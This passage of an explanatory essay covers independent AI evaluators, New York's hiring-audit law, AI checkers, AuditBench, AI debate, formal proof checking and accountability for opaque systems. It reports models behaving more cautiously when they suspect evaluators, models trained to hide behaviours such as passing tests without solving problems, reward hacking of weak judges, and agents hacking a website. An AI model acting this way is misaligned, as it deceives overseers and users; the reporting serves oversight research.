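Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's case for deep access. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information is commercially sensitive and some could help malicious actors. Evaluators can examine this information and report their conclusions. The company wants them to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and says they should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. It has also engaged the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Rules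 about shares and funding remove some of the more obvious reasons to please the company, though they do not prevent friendships.

The other dispute is over redaction. Amodei's proposal let Anthropic remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to withhold material defeats the purpose. Edwards expects politics and commercial interests to determine what companies remove.

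An early test came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

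METR also disagreed publicly with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This disagreement is some evidence against capture, though it comes from only the first weeks of the new arrangement. Outsiders still have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. An oversight body that read the full report, as AAL-3 would require, could check whether the redactions were justified and still keep the redacted material secret.

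Evaluators also depend on companies for practical help. METR refuses funding from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones, but it uses large amounts of free computing on their models. When it investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, OpenAI provided about $400,000 in free credits. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute. A search that took one day at the higher limit would have taken ten days at the lower one.

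OpenAI raised the limit, and METR published a detailed report. But an investigator should not have to ask the company under investigation for the resources to continue. A public agency could pay for the computing, or the law could require companies to supply a fixed amount.

Critics also object to the field's wider connections. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examined the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, and found shared board members, former AI company staff and money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Its sequel, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the forum's conflict-of-interest rules miss recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers, and that they cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back.

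These connections do not show that any particular finding is wrong. Banning people from taking a job with a company for, say, two years after they audit it would deprive audits of less expertise than excluding everyone who once worked for an AI company. Brundage and colleagues want such waiting periods for moves in both directions, and rules that stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

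### When the answers depend on who is asking

An independent auditor with full access can still get unrepresentative results. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave leading models the same tasks but varied what they told the models about the user. The effects were small on average. But when told that the user worked at an AI laboratory, the models tended to answer more cautiously, and their written reasoning was longer and more critical.

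In older models, this reasoning sometimes showed that the model had identified the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that in newer models "that's actually no longer visible". An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model's answer is typical just because its reasoning does not mention an audit.

The finding matters for auditors who work inside companies, because they may see the more cautious behaviour if their accounts or questions look like those of employees. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 2% of conversations with ordinary users but only 1% of those with apparent employees, and the agreed limit is 1.5%. An auditor mistaken for an employee who ran 2,000 tests would expect about 20 mistakes, below the limit of 30, and approve the model. The model would make about 40 mistakes in 2,000 conversations with ordinary users.

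Chiodo proposes sampling the model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being tested. The benefits office could put invented claims into the normal queue, written and scanned like any others, and compare the model's summaries with those from a declared audit. Steinhardt objects that sampling ordinary use does not help to anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both methods, because unusual tests can reveal rare dangers and samples from normal use show how the system treats most people.

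### What New York City's agency missed

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes it as the first law in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and has to check the private auditors' work.

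The required calculation is simple. If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75. Confirming that the right applicants were counted takes more work. The audits cover only race, ethnicity and sex, so a tool that rejected most older applicants could still get a good result.

Few employers have published an audit of their hiring tools. Gerchick et al. (2025) collected every audit they could find by early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. These included audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement in New York hiring. But employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description.

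In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same set and found at least 17 potential cases.

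Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. The department had a formal enforcement workbook but had not used it for these reviews, and it had not consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

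The department also relied mainly on complaints, many of which probably never reached it. State auditors tested the city's telephone hotline and found that it misdirected 75% of their calls about hiring tools. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. If real callers had the same experience, only a quarter of telephone complaints would have reached the department.

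In reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources. The lack of evidence means little, because the department had relied mainly on a faulty complaints system and reviews that found almost nothing. The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It agreed to consult the technology office but would not commit to investigating all the potential violations.

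Unused expertise explains most of this failure better than a lack of expertise does. The city already had a workbook and a technology office, and checking whether a company has properly posted its results doesn't require a machine-learning engineer. The state auditors may have been wrong about some of the 17 cases, which remain unconfirmed. But even if they were wrong about eight, the department would still have missed at least eight of the other nine.

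A lack of expertise may explain some of the rest. A reviewer who does not know that a data set is unsuitable may see no reason to ask for help. A workbook that made consultation compulsory for certain questions would reduce this problem, though the consultation would still take someone's time. The city could test this by giving the same staff the workbook, access to the technology office and 32 new audits that state auditors had already reviewed. If the staff then found most of the problems, the department would need better procedures more than new specialists.

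The technology office also has weaknesses. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit, which noted that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The office replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. The longer list is welcome, but the office still cannot advise on tools that agencies have not reported.

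### Audit laws and promises in December 2026

American lawmakers have chosen different mixtures of public and private expertise.

| Measure | Status | Who checks | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | Government bodies, using companies' disclosures | Companies' claims about risks and safeguards |
| California, SB 813 | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Independent organisations with state certification, in a voluntary scheme | AI models and systems |
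| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed in July 2026 | Independent auditors | Whether companies keep their own promises |
| Massachusetts bill | Before a conference committee in mid-November | Independent auditors and evaluators | Compliance each year, and catastrophic risks about every four months |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced; unlikely to pass in this Congress | Independent auditors | Whether the largest developers' safety practices are good enough |

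California's SB 53 relies most on the government's own ability to check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies may verify what the companies say. This uses the companies' expertise, but public bodies need enough of their own to recognise a weak claim. Singer and colleagues want California to strengthen its ability to evaluate.

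California's governor approved SB 813 on 9 September, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The California State Senate describes it as a voluntary framework in which the state's Government Operations Agency sets requirements for independent verifiers, including their expertise. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to certify the verifiers. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The registry would help a city council find an auditor, but not judge the quality of the auditor's last report.

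Illinois went further by making audits compulsory. The annual audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law requires a profession that does not yet exist. The delay until 2028 leaves time to train some auditors. Irwin considers the requirement fairly light because auditors compare companies with their own promises, so a company can pass more easily by promising less. New York lawmakers included outside audits in the first draft of their RAISE Act but dropped them before the governor signed it.

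The Massachusetts bill would require much more. If it covered six companies, auditors would have to complete six compliance audits and about 18 risk evaluations every year. Evaluators would also get access to models before release and could question the companies. The FRONTIER Act would require fewer examinations but harder judgements, because deciding whether a safeguard is good enough takes an outside standard. Krywko notes that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

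At the White House, six companies have promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which is the nearest deadline. Anthropic describes the underlying pledge as a commitment to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording would cover both a team that spends years inside a company with access to every model and one that tests a single model for three weeks.

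## Using AI systems to audit AI systems

Because there are too few auditors, developers and some public bodies are turning to AI models to check other AI systems. In Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI*, published in 2025, Alan Shark of George Mason University argues that people cannot keep up with the number and speed of automated decisions, while software can examine millions of them without getting tired. He also cautions that the checker may have the same blind spots as the system it checks, that managers may trust it too readily, and that someone still has to audit the checker.

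### How an AI checker works

An AI checker is usually a language model. It receives written criteria and something to examine, such as a transcript, a log or a document, and returns a score or a flag. The city's benefits office could give a checker the transcript of a claimant's call and the page the case summariser wrote, with the criterion that the summary must include any explanation the claimant gave for an unusual deposit. The checker would flag summaries that omitted such an explanation.

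Before relying on the flags, the office would need to know how often a specialist would agree with them. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to align an automated checker with specialists, which the team tried on AI answers about the news. They first asked senior experts to assess real answers and explain their reasons, then turned the recurring reasons into written standards. Other experts independently applied these standards to a set of answers, and a senior expert settled their disagreements. The team then adjusted the checker to match the experts' labels as closely as possible and tested it on about 150 labelled items they had held back.

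| Question | Agreement between two experts (α) | Judge's match with the experts' labels (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of six types of source does the answer cite? | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Is the source state-controlled? | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Is the answer neutral? | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of the judge's flags that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of real cases it flags:

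F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The two columns use different scales, so the 0.97 does not mean that the judge outperformed the experts.

Goldfarb and colleagues also asked two AI coding agents to devise their own standards for judging sources. Agreement with the experts about which sources were bad was 0.79 for the expert-guided judge, and 0.30 and 0.03 for the two unguided agents, where 0 means chance. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the unguided agents had to guess what the experts wanted without seeing any of their labels. It does show that a capable model will not necessarily arrive at a profession's standards by itself. Several of the researchers work at Forum AI, which is developing the method. They acknowledge that a different panel of experts might have produced different labels.

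### When most flags are false

Rare categories are hard to test, so Goldfarb and colleagues included more examples of them than would normally occur. This makes the measurement more reliable, but a smaller share of a checker's flags will be correct in normal use, where faults are rarer.

Consider 10,000 benefit decisions, 100 of which contain a serious fault. A checker catches 95% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound decisions. It therefore raises 95 correct flags and 495 false ones, 590 in all, and only 16% of them point to a real fault. In general, if *b* is the share of cases with a fault, *r* the share of faults the checker catches and *f* the share of sound cases it wrongly flags:

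share of flags that are real = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

| Faults in 10,000 cases | Real flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | About 500 | 2% |

If the supplier had tested this checker on 500 faulty and 500 sound decisions, it could truthfully have advertised an F1 of 0.95, but the F1 on the office's own caseload would be 0.28. A council should therefore ask what share of the decisions in the test were faulty.

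The checker would still reduce the work substantially. At 20 minutes per case, a person would need about 417 eight-hour days to examine all 10,000 decisions, but about 25 to examine the 590 flagged ones. Five faults would remain among the unexamined decisions.

The person who sorts the flags has to be able to recognise a real fault, and recognising a misapplied rule requires knowledge of benefits law. They will also see about five false alarms for every real fault, so they may start dismissing flags too quickly.

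The office could pass the 590 flags to a second checker with the same error rates. If the two made their errors independently, the second would keep about 90 of the real flags and 25 of the false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags would be real. If it made exactly the same errors as the first, all 590 would remain.

### Shared blind spots

AI models tend to make the same errors, as human auditors do when they share a test suite. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this tendency was stronger among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, after allowing for the agreement that comes from being right more often. This is a problem for auditors, who most need automated help with capable models because people find those models'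 mistakes hardest to spot.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had pairs of models judge the same claims, using 15 models and five sets of data. The correlation between their errors was about 0.25. To see what this means, take two checkers that are each wrong about 10% of claims. Independent errors would coincide on 1% of claims, but with a correlation of 0.25 they coincide on:

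0.1 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.25%

In 10,000 claims, both checkers would be wrong about 325, instead of the 100 expected if their errors were independent. The second checker would be right about 68% of the claims the first got wrong, instead of 90%. It is still worth having, but the office would overestimate its value by assuming independence. The correlation may also be higher when one model checks text that another has written, which the study did not test.

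Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of another type of automated judge. The cause is unclear. The judges may have learned from similar data, applied the instructions too literally, or missed unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. Changing the model will not help if the criteria are at fault.

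Checkers can also miss the same error because they rely on the same faulty record. A checker with only the transcript of Dora Hale's call would find "alone" where she said "a loan", so it would have no reason to flag the summary for omitting her explanation. A checker from another developer would probably do no better with the same transcript, but a weaker model with the recording might catch the error.

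The council could use planted faults to measure how often two checkers miss the same faults, as well as to compare Alder with Birch. Suppose the office hides 200 faults in old claims and each checker misses 20. If their errors were independent, they would share about 2 misses. If they share 12 misses, the second checker catches only 8 of the 20 faults the first missed, when its individual score suggests it would catch about 18.

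### AI agents that investigate

The checkers described so far examine whatever someone gives them. An AI agent can also investigate, choosing its own questions and tools. To test how well this works, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and taught them not to admit it. The behaviours included writing programs that passed particular tests without solving the problem, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

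An investigating agent questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another AI model judged any of the guesses correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. Its success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. The average success rate across all tools was 22.2% on the group of models that were hardest to audit.

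The agent was good at finding behaviours that showed up in ordinary conversation, such as flattery. In 60 of 64 runs, it also identified models that withheld information to protect animals. It usually missed a model that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent got a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training method.

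The agent often failed even when it had the right tool or evidence. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a basic text-completion tool, the agent never used it. A technique meant to make the models more honest led them to confess to faults they did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. In another case, the agent read summaries that described a model becoming steadily more enthusiastic, but mistook this for a tendency to tell users what they wanted to hear.

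The scoring was generous, since a run counted as successful if at least one of its ten guesses was right, and someone would still have to test them all. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model far weaker than the best current ones, so these rates probably understate what agents can now find. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that develop unintentionally. Automated checks on systems in use also have weaknesses. In October 2026 METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's automated monitoring of its own agents.

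### Debates that non-specialists judge

A councillor who cannot assess a flag might be able to judge an argument about it. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker model decides between them. The proposal assumes that defending a falsehood convincingly is harder than refuting it. In Hale's case, one system would defend the refusal and the other would challenge it. If the second system pointed to the handwritten 3 in her letter, the councillor could check that digit and settle the dispute.

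*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provided the best-known early evidence on debate between AI systems. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a story they could not read. The AI debaters had the story and could quote from it, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% without help to 88%, and AI judges' from 48% to 76%. But some of this gain came from seeing parts of a hidden text, whereas an auditor can often read the documents herself.

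Later experiments used harder cases. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief. Both teams also tested a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer about half the time.

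| Human judges | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, 2025 | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Little-known science, 2026 | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Hearing both sides helped people more than hearing one. But after the debates on little-known science, the judges were still wrong more than 40% of the time on questions with two possible answers. Combining the judges' votes, weighted by how confident each judge was, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the debate together made almost no difference.

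People can also respond to style instead of evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, fallacies, unnecessary length or a misleading emphasis on early information. These tactics moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. The researchers kept only manipulations that swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect in ordinary debates may be smaller. It could also be larger if developers trained the debaters to win.

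Results for AI judges are mixed. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4% but reduced that of a small Google model, Gemma, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible explanation. They had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming and logic problems, using an AI critic's opinion of each answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, the critic recognised wrong answers better than the judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a council could test for both conditions before using such a system. A single critique gave most of the benefit, so the council might not need a full debate.

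Debate may be more useful during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics by rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. The model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. When the researchers added a critic that argued against each answer, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. In early trials, however, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so the researchers limited the critic to 150 words.

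### A proof that nobody has to read

The best case for automated checking comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form a computer can check, and no conventional paper. At ten seconds a line, one person working full time would need more than 23 years to read the code.

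Checking a proof can be far easier than finding it. For example, finding the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes some work, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of rules, so it doesn't matter how an AI found the step.

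Lean's kernel could itself contain an error, as it has before. Mathematicians therefore ran several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules of the proof passed the kernel, and that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Two of the checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof, provided that standard set theory is sound.

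Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had found the proof. This conflict of interest would be serious in most audits, but it hardly matters here because anyone with enough computing power can repeat the checks, and dozens of people reported compiling the proof.

None of these programs can check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports a related problem with 290 theorems that OpenAI had released with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had never said that it did, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed so.

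Specialists had written and checked a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge proved it. Loeffler and Stoll published the statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof, so nobody could have worded it to fit. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts in Lean and number theory had carefully examined the statement in Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics. Two separate programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

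### Why few audit criteria can be stated so exactly

Audit criteria usually contain words such as "honest", "fair" or "neutral", and specialists may disagree about how to apply them. The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, concerns objects that mathematicians have defined completely. Goldfarb and colleagues concluded that no single measure captures neutrality. Their experts settled on a flowchart that ends in a verdict of "approximate neutrality", but two experts using it did not always agree. A program can apply such a flowchart consistently, but it cannot prove that the flowchart captures neutrality.

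Other criteria depend on facts outside the computer. In the benefits office, people would still have to settle part of each of these questions:

| Criterion | What a program can check exactly | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The entitlement program follows the regulations | Whether it matches a formal version of the rules for every possible income and rent | Whether the formal version means the same as the regulations |
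| The recorded income is correct | Whether it equals a figure someone has typed from the letter | What the handwriting says |
| The fraud score rates at most 3% of honest claimants as high risk | The percentage, once someone has labelled each claimant | Which claimants were honest |
| The summary is fair to the claimant | Whether it includes certain required fields | Which facts matter in this case |

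The entitlement program comes closest to the mathematical case. A programmer could prove that it returns "entitled" exactly when a claimant's recorded income and rent are within the limits. The proof would cover every possible claim, including Hale's, but the program would still refuse her because her recorded income is €810.

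## Who answers when the overseers cannot follow the evidence

Even if a programmer proved the entitlement program correct, someone would still have to answer for the decision to refuse Dora Hale. In Bovens's account of accountability, an actor informs a forum, the forum questions the actor, and the actor may face consequences. Dependence on specialists weakens all three stages.

### What dependence on specialists does to accountability

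An official can report only what she knows. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) imagine a public employee who uses software to rank job applicants. Her managers encourage her to use it for every vacancy, leave her little time for anything else, and have not taught her when it is unsuitable. If a rejected applicant asks for her reasons, she can truthfully say that the rating seemed the best guide available. Loi and Spielkamp argue that no reasonable questioner should be satisfied with this answer, although she is hiding nothing.

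The forum may not know what to ask. For example, a councillor may need a specialist to tell her to ask how many refusals rest on a misread figure, as well as how accurate the letter reader is. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that even a regulator with the legal power to require transparency may be unable to assess whether a system is transparent.

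Consequences may then fall on the wrong person. The caseworker signed Hale's refusal, so he is the easiest person to discipline, but he did not choose the suppliers or set his own workload. Loi and Spielkamp warn that the public may have a right to answers from the official who used a tool, but not from that official's manager or the tool's developer, whose choices may have mattered just as much.

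### Many hands, responsibility gaps and excuses

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where programmers, managers and suppliers all shape the result. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called a responsibility gap. A machine that learns may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen or controlled, so blaming either seems unfair. People may also claim such a gap as an excuse when they could have known about the danger.

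| Situation | Example in the benefits office | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | One supplier's program misreads a wage, another's loses an explanation, and the caseworker reads only the summary | Each for their own part, and the manager who combined the parts |
| Responsibility gap | After an update, the fraud score reacts to a pattern that no reasonable test would have revealed | Possibly nobody is to blame, but the city can still compensate people and repair the system |
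| Excuse | The manual warns that the letter reader fails on dim photographs, and the office accepts them unchecked | The manager who ignored the warning |

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. This test can fail when several parties contribute to the harm. Suppose the entitlement program has the extra rule that counts unexplained deposits as income. With both errors, Hale's total is €810 plus €500, or €1,310. If either the letter reader or the transcriber alone had worked, the total would have been €810, still above the €700 limit, so each supplier can truthfully say that the office would have refused Hale anyway.

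Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose a way to grade responsibility in such cases, which they designed for groups of AI agents and robots. It looks for a minimal set of acts that would have had to be different to prevent the harm, if necessary while holding certain other events fixed. If the set contains *x* acts and the test holds *y* events fixed, each act gets a degree of responsibility of:

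1 / (*x* + *y*)

Preventing Hale's refusal would have required correcting both errors, so *x* is 2, *y* is 0, and each error gets a degree of ½. Without the rule about deposits, correcting the wage alone would have been enough, and the letter reader's error would get a degree of 1. These degrees are not shares of the damages and need not add up to 1. Du and Chen separately report whether each party had a duty, whether the party breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. They intend the result to inform a court's judgement, not replace it.

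Responsibility gaps are probably rarer than they look, because foreseeing a kind of error is much easier than foreseeing a particular one. Nobody could have predicted that the letter reader would take Hale's 3 for an 8, but anyone buying such a program could have predicted that it would misread some digits, and the office could have planned for that.

### "Nobody understood the system, so nobody is to blame"

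This argument has two premises:

1. Nobody involved understood how the system reached its result.
2. People are not to blame for results that they did not understand.

The first premise may well be true for a component such as the letter reader, but the second is much weaker. A landlord who knows nothing about boilers is still at fault if he never has his boiler serviced and it poisons a tenant. He did not need to understand combustion to know that boilers can be dangerous and that he could not check this one himself. Similarly, Loi and Spielkamp hold that when people delegate a task to a machine, the delegation remains their own act. As Kroll argued about inscrutability, adopting an opaque system is a choice, and others can ask what the official did to find out whether it was safe.

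Ignorance excuses people who could not reasonably have known better, and officials can also argue that they had no alternative. Suppose the city must decide 40,000 claims a year, each claim takes two hours by hand, and the staff have 48,000 working hours in total. Without software, they could decide only 24,000 claims, leaving 16,000 claimants waiting. If every suitable product contains a component that nobody can fully explain, the officials must choose between an opaque system and this backlog. Engin and colleagues acknowledge that a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would materially improve people's lives.

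This is a good defence of buying the system, but not of everything the officials did afterwards. If the software cuts the work to one hour per claim, the staff have 8,000 hours to spare. If they refused 8,000 claims, opening the original letter before each refusal would take about 667 hours, at five minutes each. The officials would have had time for that check, even though they could not have managed without the software. If the council had cut the staff until no spare hours remained, the councillors who set the budget would have to answer for the missing check. The caseworker has the strongest excuse, provided he had neither the time to open the letters nor the power to change the procedure.

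### The Post Office and Horizon

The UK Post Office's Horizon system was accounting software, not AI, but it shows how badly courts can go wrong when they rely on a system that nobody in the courtroom has examined. Fujitsu supplied Horizon to the Post Office, and self-employed subpostmasters ran most of the local branches. When the software showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office often held the subpostmaster responsible and brought a prosecution itself. *UK Government Seeks Expert Views On Computer Evidence* (Biles, 2025) puts the number of prosecutions for offences such as theft and false accounting at more than 700. *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (Dillon) puts it at more than 900, perhaps because it includes cases brought by other bodies.

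The law made these cases hard to defend. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that section 69 of a 1984 Act had required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section without replacing it. From 2000 the courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless there was evidence that it might not have. Such evidence would shift the burden of proof back to the prosecution, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant without access to the system was unlikely to have any.

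Computers usually work, but the presumption that they do is less reliable in prosecutions. Prosecutors choose cases in which something seems to have gone wrong, and a software fault may be the cause. Suppose a network has 10,000 branches, and in one year theft causes a shortfall at 20 of them and a software fault causes one at another 10. The software has worked correctly at 99.9% of the branches, yet it has caused a third of the shortfalls. If the Post Office prosecuted all 30 subpostmasters and the courts trusted the software, ten innocent people could be convicted.

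More than 550 subpostmasters eventually proved the faults in a joint civil case, *Bates v Post Office*. Their lawyers obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known errors, which the Post Office had at first resisted disclosing, and expert witnesses for both sides analysed them. In December 2019 the High Court found that bugs had repeatedly caused false shortfalls, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. Much of the decisive evidence was in records that Fujitsu had kept for its own engineers, so getting access to the evidence had been more of an obstacle than its technical difficulty.

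Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence in January 2025 and closed it that April. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69 in February 2026, so that prosecutors would have to offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable. In March she instead proposed legislation and court rules for challenging and testing computer evidence. The presumption was still in force then, and Parallel Parliament records one peer objecting to "the absurdity that computer evidence is held to be reliable". GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion".

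Corrections have also been slow. Lord Beamish told the Lords about a postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998 and who received the letter overturning her conviction in early 2026, according to Parallel Parliament. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support. Its review of those cases was still unfinished in July, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

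Other subpostmasters are contesting convictions based on Capture, a program that some branches used in the 1990s, before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (2026) reports that an influential group told the Post Office there was a "clear case" that these convictions were unsafe. Section 69 was still in force then, so if the group is right, the rule did not protect those defendants, and reinstating it might not be enough.

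### DNA software that could pass its audits

In the Horizon trials, the prosecution did not have to show that the software worked. American crime laboratories do test their DNA software before using it in criminal cases, but the tests can meet the relevant standard and still leave out much of what a court needs to know.

The software helps when a sample contains DNA from several people. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

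LR = P(DNA results | the suspect contributed) / P(DNA results | the suspect did not contribute)

A ratio of 1,000 means the results are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed DNA as if he did not. It does not mean the odds are 1,000 to 1 that he did. If the other evidence put the odds at 1 to 10,000, a ratio of 1,000 would raise them only to 1 to 10.

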